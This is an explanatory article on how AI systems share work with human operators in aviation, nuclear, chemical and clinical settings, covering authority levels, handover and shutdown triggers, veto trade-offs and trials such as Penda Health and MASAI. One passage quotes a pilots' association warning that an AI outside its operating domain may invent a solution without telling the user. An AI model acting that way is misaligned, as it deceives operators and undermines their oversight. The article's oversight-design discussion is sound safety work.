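# AI alongside human operators in safety-critical industries, with triggers for handover and shutdown

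## Operators, protection systems and what AI changes

In industries such as aviation, medicine, energy and chemical processing, a failure can kill people or badly damage property and the environment. Operators in these industries (pilots, air traffic controllers, clinicians, and the staff who run plants and power grids) have worked with automatic equipment for decades. AI systems now advise some of them and sometimes act alongside them. Designers have to decide how much the AI may do and when to take control away from it.

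In a hypothetical chemical plant, with invented numbers, an operator in a control room monitors a reactor, a vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. A conventional controller keeps the vessel near a target temperature, the set-point, by opening and closing a cooling-water valve. Every ten minutes, an AI system trained on several years of the plant's records proposes a new set-point that should raise the yield, such as 182 °C instead of 180 °C. The operator accepts or rejects the proposal. At 190 °C an alarm sounds. At 200 °C a separate protection system, with its own sensors and valves, cuts off the feed and turns the cooling fully on, whatever the operator and the AI are doing.

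### Supervisory control and the layers of protection

The operator in this plant practises supervisory control, which means setting goals for a machine, watching it act, and stepping in when it acts badly. A pilot who dials an altitude into an autopilot does the same. The temperature controller and a traditional autopilot are conventional automation and follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. The AI changes the arrangement by taking over some of the goal-setting that the person used to do.

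Engineers use several layers of protection, not supervision alone, to keep an ordinary disturbance in a hot reactor from becoming an accident. Normal control corrects most disturbances before anyone notices them. When it cannot, an alarm alerts the operator, who needs time to find and correct the fault. If the temperature rises by 1 °C a minute, the operator has ten minutes between the alarm and the 200 °C limit, but at 5 °C a minute, only two. The next layer is the protection system, which compares a measurement with a fixed limit and stops the process when the measurement crosses it. Engineers call this a trip.

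Much of a trip's value comes from its independence. If the controller, the alarm and the AI shared a temperature sensor, a reading 15 degrees too low would defeat all three, but the protection system has its own sensor. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) apply the same principle in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They favour several independent and redundant layers, so that safety never depends on just one, and the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can then analyse how it fails.

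Trips interrupt production, and every demand on a protection system is another chance for it to fail. The regulators give a hypothetical case in which an AI causes more trips without touching the controls. It analyses maintenance data from a nuclear station's turbine plant and identifies tasks that the station could drop. With less maintenance, the turbine trips unnecessarily more often, which trips the reactor, so the reactor's protection system has to act more often than it should.

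An AI adviser can also weaken the middle layer, because the operator who must respond to the alarm has spent the shift accepting the AI's proposals. If the operator understands the process less well as a result, two layers that look separate on a diagram can fail together.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of how this happens is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which discusses process plants and flight decks under conventional automation. Bainbridge observed that designers may see operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. She also observed that operators are left with the tasks designers cannot work out how to automate, which form an arbitrary collection and come with little support.

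Most of the operator's remaining work is watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cites comparisons in which experienced process operators moved a plant from one level of output to another smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made the process swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may be a novice again when the automation fails. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Taking over requires more skill than average because something has probably already gone wrong.

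Operators also lose knowledge of the plant when they rarely use it. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Monitoring is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log is a poor remedy, because people can write numbers down without taking them in. If a plant installs a computer because it weighs more variables, and faster, than a person can, then no person can check its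 decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and where human judgement was too weak for the job in the first place, Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point for supervisory control, where someone without the skills of the job would not know what to look for and would be useless when they had to take over.

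Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies and gives no figure for how fast skills fade. The argument is strong only where failures are rare. She noted that operators get plenty of practice when alarms come many times a day. The problem grows as automation improves, so she suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

### Too much reliance and too little

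An operator is out of the loop when they lack detailed, current knowledge of the process because something else has been controlling it. Bainbridge described this condition without using the name. She argued that operators' mental picture of the process comes from predictions and decisions they have already made about it, and takes time to build up. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. This working habit doesn't establish a minimum time for taking control, but it took longer than the ten minutes, or two, that operators have after the alarm in the reactor example.

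Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Suppose the plant changes its raw material and the reaction now runs hotter. The AI proposes 188 °C, which is too high for the new material, and the operator, who has accepted four hundred sound proposals in a row, accepts this one too. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a synthesis of research from several fields, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) link this habit to the fluent, confident way AI systems present their output. They also warn that detailed explanations, which designers add to help people judge the output, may overload a busy user and make the bias worse.

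Under-trust, the opposite error, means rejecting sound advice. Ahmed and colleagues note that people may give up on an accurate system after seeing it fail once. People also refuse to use machines for reasons other than distrust. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual, and she connected this with the importance of skill to the people who have it.

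CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect that some operators in nuclear control rooms may second-guess everything the AI does, while others may assume it is always right and stop watching, which would make them ineffective as a backup. Telling operators to check every recommendation adds to their workload. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

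### What a learned component changes

All of this applies to conventional automation, and AI adds difficulties that come from how developers build it. Programmers write the rules of a conventional controller, whereas a learned component, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from the data and training method its developers choose. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of their present equipment and readily spot a circuit that malfunctions. With many AI systems, users have little information about how an output follows from the inputs.

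A learned component also has an operating domain, the stated range of conditions for which its developers designed and tested it. Outside that range, its outputs can be wrong but look normal. If the reactor's new raw material contains an impurity that appears nowhere in the training records, the AI will still output a temperature, which may well be an ordinary-looking 183 °C with no error message. The regulators describe a case that looks milder, in which a plant takes a camera system trained to detect fire in an auxiliary building and uses it in a room full of safety equipment. The system is still detecting fire, but its developers never tested it under the new conditions.

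Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because a good controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. Conventional software can also produce plausible errors, for instance when a programmer types the wrong constant, but an engineer can usually check the result against a specification. For a learned component, the specification is often little more than a set of examples, which may not include the case that matters.

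Safety engineers typically list the ways a part can fail and provide for each. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick shut or leak. Nobody has a comparable list for a neural network, and the regulators warn that its failures may arise and spread in unexpected ways. They doubt that testing alone can give enough assurance, and in 2024 they knew of no method for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail. They look instead to the equipment around the AI, such as a conventional limit on its output. In the reactor plant, a fixed rule could reject any proposal above 185 °C, which would have stopped the 188 °C proposal in the earlier example but not an incorrect proposal of 183 °C.

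The regulators also distinguish automation from AI-enabled autonomy. Automation performs a specific task according to predefined rules. Their example is the reactor protection system, which acts when a measured quantity passes a defined limit. Autonomy is the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. By this standard, the protection system is automation and contains no AI, even though it can take the most drastic action in the control room, stopping the whole process without a person's approval. The AI that proposes set-points has very little autonomy as long as a person approves each proposal. How much authority it has, meaning what it may do without a person's approval, is a separate decision from whether to use AI.

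### Research on people working with AI

Experiments are needed to show how far Bainbridge's findings apply to learned systems, but the existing experiments are hard to combine. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, started from 640 articles and found 24 that examined real users with a concrete AI system in a safety-critical industry. Seventeen of these concerned healthcare. Across all 24, seven had no term for what happened between person and machine, and the others variously called it interaction, collaboration, partnership or handover. The reviewers rated each system's maturity themselves on a nine-level scale. They placed none at the top level, proven in operation, and eleven had not progressed beyond laboratory validation.

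Newer reviews have more studies to draw on, but the field they describe is still scattered. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) covers 104 empirical studies from 2015 to 2025 and is not limited to safety-critical work. Games and entertainment account for 19% of the studies, aviation and defence together for 12%, and healthcare for 9%. Energy and process plants are not among the fields listed. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers on "human-AI teams" by who depends on whom, who leads and how members communicate, and found five kinds of team. The teams in these papers include a person and an AI checking faces at the door of a building, and two people and an AI taking reconnaissance photographs from the air. Hughes and Habli question whether findings from one kind of team hold for another.

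Many papers also leave out facts that a control-room designer would need. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers in full for *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, and only 20 of those papers specified who could see the AI's output. They chose the papers for variety, so the share does not describe the whole field. In a control room with two operators, it matters a good deal whether both saw the proposal that one accepted. Applying a finding about trust from a video game, or from a radiologist working alone with an AI, to a reactor control room requires further argument.

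### Four events that people call "shutdown"

Imprecise terms also cause problems in the control room. Suppose the plant now lets the AI change set-points without approval. If someone then says the system "shut down", they may mean any of four events, which require different equipment and people.

| Event | What happens | In the reactor plant |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Control passes from the AI to a person | The operator chooses the set-points; the reactor keeps running |
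| Automatic fallback | Control passes from the AI to a simpler, verified backup controller without waiting for a person | A fixed schedule of tested set-points replaces the AI's; the reactor keeps running |
| Plant shutdown | The physical process stops | The protection system cuts the feed at 200 °C; the AI may still be connected |
| Suspension | The organisation takes the AI out of service across a site or fleet because its measured performance has declined | Managers withdraw the AI from every reactor on the site after a review of several months' results |

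Disconnecting the AI and stopping the reactor solve different problems, and confusing them can be dangerous. Disconnecting the AI does not cool a reactor that is already too hot, and an AI that proposed a bad set-point may propose it again after the reactor is stopped and restarted. A handover or an automatic fallback usually starts from a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that removes some or all of the AI's authority. The trip at 200 °C responds only to the temperature, regardless of what the AI is doing. Suspending the AI depends on a record of its performance over more than one shift.

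The events can also follow one another, as when an operator takes over and then decides to stop the plant. Which of them is workable depends largely on how fast the process moves and how much it costs to stop. Bainbridge thought the process should stop automatically where stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. An operator can shut a process down by hand if there are several minutes to work out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, thoroughly drilled manual responses may give the operator more time. When a failure develops within seconds, as it can in a pressurised-water reactor, only a reliable automatic response is adequate. Bainbridge concluded that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

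## Deciding how much authority the AI gets

Designers have to decide early how much authority an AI system gets, because the alarms, the backup equipment and the operators' training all depend on it. They need to know what the task is, how much harm a wrong output could do, whether anyone would notice the error, and how much time would be left to correct it.

The AI's task needs a precise description. For example, "proposes a reactor set-point every ten minutes, which the operator enters by hand" specifies what the AI produces and who acts on it, while "supports the operator" could describe almost anything. In a conference paper for aviation regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests also asking what the system should not be used for. The worst consequence is the harm that would follow if nobody corrected the output. In the reactor plant, a set-point of 188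 °C with the hotter-running raw material might raise the temperature until only the protection system, which trips at 200 °C, could prevent an accident.

Suppose the operator needs three minutes to notice and understand a temperature rise, and extra cooling takes another four minutes to work. If the temperature climbs from 188 °C by 1 °C a minute, it reaches the 200 °C trip point in twelve minutes, which leaves enough time for both. At 5 °C a minute, it reaches the trip point in less than two and a half minutes, too soon for the operator to use their authority to overrule the AI.

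If someone would notice an error in time, the AI can act and the person can step in. Otherwise the designer can restrict the outputs until even the worst permitted one is tolerable, have a separate device catch the errors, or hold each output back until someone has checked it. Sometimes none of these works, and CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC accept that in certain nuclear applications the consequences of failure may be so serious that using AI would be very hard to justify. They also weigh the benefits. If an AI takes over hazardous work in a glove box (a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through built-in gloves), the risk of damage to the cabinet may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers avoid.

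### Levels of authority in aviation

The most detailed scale of authority comes from aviation. EASA set out Levels 1 to 3 in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), which is non-binding guidance. The agency's current list also has a Level 0, for AI that works in the background. Most of the examples below are EASA's.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person can do | Example |
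|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Has no direct contact with the AI | Background analysis of sensor data |
| 1A, augmentation | Organises information or makes predictions from it | Makes every decision | A forecast of an aircraft's climb rate |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the person choose between options | Makes every decision | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or changes |
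| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions under the person's direction | Can check every decision and intervene in every action | An automatic landing that the pilot can abandon |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions itself and shares tasks with the person | Can intervene in every action, but holds only part of the authority | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts | Can override it when an alert shows that safety requires it | One operator supervising a fleet of drones |
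| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts | Takes no part | A drone flight that nobody supervises |

The same set-point AI could be at any of four of these levels, depending on how it is used. If the operator types in each accepted proposal, it is at 1B. If the operator clicks "accept" and the AI changes the controller, it is at 2A. If the AI changes set-points on its own, it is at 2B as long as the operator follows what it does and can reverse any change, and both have the same up-to-date picture of the process. If the operator checks on it only when an alarm sounds, it is at 3A.

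The boundary between 1B and 2A is less clear than it looks in the table. EASA puts an AI that automatically carries out a pilot's own decision at 2A, yet a note in the same document allows automatic action at Level 1. The agency tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. A system with several functions takes the highest level that any of them reaches. That level is permanent, unlike ordinary automation modes, which can change during a flight. An AI that usually advises but can act alone in one phase of flight is therefore classified as one that acts alone.

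The levels don't measure how much harm a failure could do. Aviation engineers rate that separately with an assurance level. For airborne equipment, the scale runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Under Issue 02, the agency will at first refuse any AI component that contains items at A or B. For unsupervised learning, where the training data aren't labeled with the right answers, it will start with items at D. A 1B system that only advises can therefore be unacceptable if its failure could do too much harm.

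Issue 02 defined Level 3 but gave guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft's opening chapters, the draft proposes "remote oversight" for Level 3A, in which a person steps in when alerted, and "delegated oversight" for Level 3B, in which an independent system imitates a watchful person. For Level 3B, engineers would also have to show that the overseeing system works.

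### Adding consequences and detectability

Nuclear regulators put the harm from a failure into the classification itself. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC use a chart with two axes, one for how much autonomy the AI has and the other for how significant its failure would be. The axes divide the chart into four regions:

| | AI informs or assists a person's decisions | AI operates under supervision or alone |
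|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | Region 3 | Region 4 |

The regulators separate Regions 3 and 4 by whether someone can verify the output before anyone acts on it. A tool that helps engineers design or maintain a safety system belongs in Region 3. There is time to check its work, but the check must be thorough, because an undetected error could have serious effects, possibly at several reactors that use the same tool. AI-optimised control and protection algorithms belong in Region 4. People might in principle verify these outputs, but not within a reasonable time, so either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to compensate if it fails.

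This test can give a different result from the autonomy axis. An AI that only advises has little autonomy, but nobody can verify its advice if it arrives thirty seconds before the operator must act. The chart is more useful for showing a designer which facts to establish than for quantifying risk, which the regulators do not claim it can do.

The safety consultancy Adelard breaks the problem down further in a study for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) contains two risk tables. One goes by autonomy alone: systems that inform or advise carry low risk, those with limited control medium risk, and fully autonomous ones high risk. The other combines the effect of a failure with whether anyone would detect it:

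| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures detectable** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Failures undetectable** | Low | Medium | High |

Adelard counts a failure as detectable if a conventional monitor would easily catch it or it would be obvious to a person, at the time or soon after. Undetectable failures include plausible but wrong outputs, which may go unnoticed until they start to affect other parts of the plant. The ratings are relative and don't include how often failures happen, because that may be hard to determine for an AI algorithm. Adelard also recommends trying out assurance methods on systems with no more than limited control before attempting full autonomy.

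Adelard warns against taking the "low" rating for advisers at face value, because an AI that only informs or advises could still pose a high risk if it misled operators about a critical decision. An operator who is meant to check the advice can instead act on an error in it, for example by setting a valve to the wrong position. EASA applies similar reasoning to software tools in aviation organisations. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently verifies all its outputs, but if people rely on it for safety-related work without that verification, its qualification should match the risk.

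### Two systems under three schemes

The reactor plant can be used to compare the schemes, although they were written for aircraft and nuclear stations. Suppose two AI systems are proposed for the plant. One is a language model that picks out the relevant written procedure when an alarm sounds and summarises its steps for the operator. The other changes the temperature set-point without approval, but a conventional limiter keeps the set-point between 178 and 185 °C.

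The first case is an AI assistant that summarizes the procedure for the operator. The alarm sounds at 190 °C and the operator finds that the stirrer has stopped. The full procedure warns against restarting it, because unmixed chemicals have built up in the vessel and would react all at once. The summary leaves out this warning, but nothing in it looks wrong. The operator restarts the stirrer, and the reaction gives off heat faster than the protection system can remove it, even with the feed cut off and the cooling fully on. Reading the full procedure would have revealed the warning, but that takes four minutes, which is too long if the temperature is rising by 5 °C a minute.

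The set-point AI's worst error is a set-point of 185 °C when the new raw material needs 178 °C. The temperature starts to rise by 1 °C a minute, and a conventional alarm sounds after five minutes. The operator then has another ten minutes to lower the set-point, and if nobody does, the trip at 200 °C can still stop the reaction. This result depends on the limiter and on the assumed rate of temperature rise, so engineers would have to confirm that no raw material the plant might use could react much faster at 185 °C.

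| Scheme | Procedure assistant | Set-point AI with a limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation level | 1B | 2B, or 3A if the operator responds only to alarms |
| Nuclear regulators' region | 3, with the problem of Region 4 when there is no time to check | 2 |
| Adelard's risk by autonomy | Low | Medium |
| Adelard's risk by consequence and detectability | High | Low |

A designer who looked only at autonomy would worry more about the set-point AI than the stirrer. Considering consequences and detectability as well reverses that ranking. The schemes do not strictly contradict each other, because an aviation applicant would also have to carry out a safety assessment and assign an assurance level, which should reveal the stirrer's risk. The danger is that a designer will take "Level 1" to mean "low risk".

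Adelard lists chat-style assistants for operators, and systems that draw attention to particular alarms, as possible examples of minimal-risk AI if the developers can show that the AI's failures do not interfere with safety functions. This assistant does not meet that condition, because responding to the alarm is a safety function and the operator relies on the summary to do it. A chat tool that helps staff search old maintenance reports might meet it.

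The plant could reasonably let the set-point AI act within its limits and restrict the assistant more tightly. For example, the assistant might find a procedure and display its original text, including the warnings. It could still open the wrong procedure, but the operator would see the title and could compare it with the alarm.

### What European law requires of human oversight

For some systems, the law also limits the designer's choice. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state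 with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

The button is hard to design because the article requires a "safe state". If the set-point AI has just chosen 185 °C for the wrong raw material, a button that only disconnects the AI will leave the controller holding 185 °C. The button should also restore a tested set-point, such as 178 °C. It need not stop the reactor, because the article covers the AI system and not the process it controls.

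The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but Article 14 does not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as many medical devices. The list does not name chemical reactors, so whether the example plant's AI counts as high-risk would depend on the equipment rules that apply to it.

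The EU AI Act's requirements apply to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules take them into account. EASA responded on 10 November 2025 by publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The draft addresses the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the draft covers Levels 1 and 2.

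EASA, quoted in Halldale's aviation-training article *Navigating the Runway*, says that the proposal would classify AI systems by their authority and adjust the assurance requirements to their effect on safety. Operators would have to understand a system's limitations well enough to "safely intervene when necessary". The proposal would also bar safety-related systems from learning while in service, so that they keep behaving as they did when approved. For Level 2, EASA's concept paper requires that the person be able to step in on every decision or action, so an AI that a pilot could override only after an alert would fall outside the levels that the proposal covers.

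None of this is binding yet. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) described the notice as the first element of a two-stage proposal, with three months for comments. EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference lists the first notice and Proposed Issue 03 among the agency's recent work but not a second notice, so the second had probably not appeared by then. In the same paper, EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and asks for a workable role, with training, alerts, override and recovery.

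### When the person and the machine disagree

Even with the power to override, an operator needs to know which instruction to follow when a person and a machine give opposite ones. Aviation settled one such conflict after a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. They had been flying at the same altitude on crossing courses. Both carried the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which is conventional automation, not AI. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft by radio and, when a collision threatens, gives the crew a spoken command to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

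A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller had no display of the TCAS commands and did not know his instruction contradicted one.

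Germany's accident investigation bureau, in its 2004 report, cited the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to continue descending against the TCAS command. It also found that international and company instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Tupolev's flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the more important safeguard. The crew had little more than half a minute to choose between two commands from sources they had reason to trust.

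In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a command from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such a command, the controller must not try to alter the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The rule gives TCAS priority over the controller but leaves the pilots to fly the manoeuvre.

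TCAS has two advantages in this situation. It works from direct, recent measurements between the aircraft, and it has already coordinated the escape with the other crew. A pilot who overrules it may spoil the escape the other pilot is relying on. To give an AI similar priority, a designer would have to show that it has comparable advantages and that engineers have tested its behaviour as thoroughly as TCAS's fixed logic. In the reactor plant, the protection system should have the highest authority, followed by the operator and then the AI, and everyone on shift should know this order before an alarm sounds.

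### Whether a human veto always adds safety

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's article that humans "must remain the sole decision-making authority", with full oversight and responsibility. It cautions against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority, a position that is hard to reconcile with the partial authority of Level 2B. It argues that people can anticipate situations, whereas an AI at the edge of its operating domain may stop answering or invent a solution without telling the user. The association has an interest in protecting its members' role, but this technical argument does not depend on that interest.

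A veto can also be useful in engineering. Adelard notes that human supervision can reduce risk by restricting the AI's authority or cross-checking its output. One possible restriction it mentions is a ban on using fully autonomous AI for safety-critical functions without effective supervision.

An operator's veto may not be effective, because some failures will look normal to the operator. Adelard concludes that designers cannot assume the person will intervene. A complacent operator may not be looking at all. An unused veto does little harm unless designers leave out a limiter or a backup because the safety argument relies on the operator to catch failures.

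Operators can also veto correct outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. The operator stops 6 of the wrong ones but also refuses about 50 of the 990 correct ones (1 in 20). The veto may still be worthwhile for a set-point AI, because refusing a correct proposal leaves the reactor at 180 °C and loses only a little yield. In collision avoidance, each of those 50 refusals could put two aircraft on a collision course.

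The trade-off can be written as an inequality. Let *w* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the operator catches, and *r* the share of correct outputs that the operator refuses. Let *H* be the harm from carrying out a wrong output and *L* the harm from refusing a correct one. The veto reduces expected harm only if

*w* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *w*) × *r* × *L*.

With the numbers above, 0.006 × *H* must exceed 0.0495 × *L*, so carrying out a wrong output must do more than about eight times as much harm as refusing a correct one. A better AI lowers *w*. If its reliability also makes the operator complacent, *c* falls too, and both changes make the veto less valuable.

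The weak point in this calculation is *w*, because engineers have no accepted way to measure it for rare failures of a learned component, and it may jump when conditions change. That uncertainty is a good reason to keep a veto over a new AI even if past results suggest that the veto does little. The case for a veto is weaker for a device such as TCAS, whose logic engineers can specify and test. It is also weaker when the person has only seconds to decide and less information than the machine.

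Designers can also make a veto work in one direction only. In the example reactor, cooler is safer, so the operator could always refuse an increase or lower the set-point. Neither the operator nor the AI could hold off the trip at 200 °C. In collision avoidance, no direction is always safe. At Überlingen, descending was correct for the Boeing but wrong for the Tupolev.

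## Dividing each decision between the person and the AI

Whatever the AI's level of authority, either the person or the AI can look at a case first, and the person may or may not know the AI's answer when forming their own judgement. For example, a radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) might see the AI's marks on a breast X-ray before studying it, or only afterwards. The AI only advises in both cases, but the radiologist is likely to make different mistakes with each order.

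### Four working arrangements

In the reactor plant, the AI advises before the operator decides. This is quick, but the operator starts from the AI's answer and may never form an independent one, which makes the pair a weaker safeguard. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI misses 10% of faults and an operator working alone also misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults go unnoticed by both. If the operator trusts the AI's silence and therefore misses 40% of the faults the AI missed, 4% go unnoticed.

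The plant could instead have the operator choose a set-point first, with the AI raising an alert if its own answer differed by more than 3 °C. This keeps the operator's judgement independent but saves no work, and operators learn to dismiss alerts if many are false. They may also take the absence of an alert as confirmation, or choose less carefully because they expect a check.

An AI saves more work if it sorts the cases, handles the routine ones and sends only the rest to a person. But if it wrongly classes a difficult case as routine, nobody sees that case. The person also gets an unusual mix of cases, which may affect how well they judge them.

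Alternatively, the AI can act unless the person objects. It might announce a change to 182 °C and make it 60 seconds later. Silence then counts as consent, whether the operator has checked the figure or is on the phone.

| Arrangement | What the person sees, and when | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises, person decides | The AI's answer, before deciding | Accepting wrong advice |
| Person decides, AI checks | The case first, then any alert | Dismissing a correct alert, or trusting a missing one |
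| AI sorts the cases | Only the cases the AI sends | Nobody catches a case sorted wrongly |
| AI acts, person can object | The AI's decision, shortly before or after it takes effect | Objecting too late or not at all |

### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has an AI check decisions after clinicians make them. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. When the officer finishes part of the patient's electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far to a language model, which returns green, yellow or red. Green displays a tick, and yellow displays a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red displays a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge, but they can keep their decision.

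Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. In an earlier version, clinicians had to request advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tested running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Red alerts at first appeared too often for missing details of a patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts.

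*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the tool in 15 clinics. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic from January to April 2025. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording alerts that nobody saw. The two groups handled 20,589 and 18,990 visits, which add up to 39,579, but the paper gives a total of 39,849. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

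After a month's introduction, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. That is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. In the first month, treatment errors had been only 4% lower, a difference that could have been chance. Penda found that clinicians were leaving many valid red alerts unresolved, so managers coached them and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to 20%, while in shadow mode it stayed at about 40%.

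The physicians rated written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may be in record-keeping. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the language model, funded the study, and several of its staff were co-authors. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool's help reported that they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

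*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial of how the tool affected patients' health. The trial covered 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment changed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, the AI group had 90 patients and the other group had 585.

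A large benefit is unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one because few treatments failed in either group. Notes improved again, and experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. Decisions that experts rate more highly may still do little for the many primary-care patients who would recover anyway.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in just 28% of cases. Clinicians had neither incentives to use the tool nor the coaching given in the earlier study, so the results show how people respond to a mandatory pop-up without that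 support.

### An AI that sorts mammograms

Breast screening provides the strongest trial evidence on sorting. In many programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, or breast X-ray. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, describes a shortage of radiologists and the repetitive task of interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of which show no signs of cancer. Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether an AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

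Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading of their mammograms. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Those that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image, according to Lund University. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and a score below 10 removed only the second reading.

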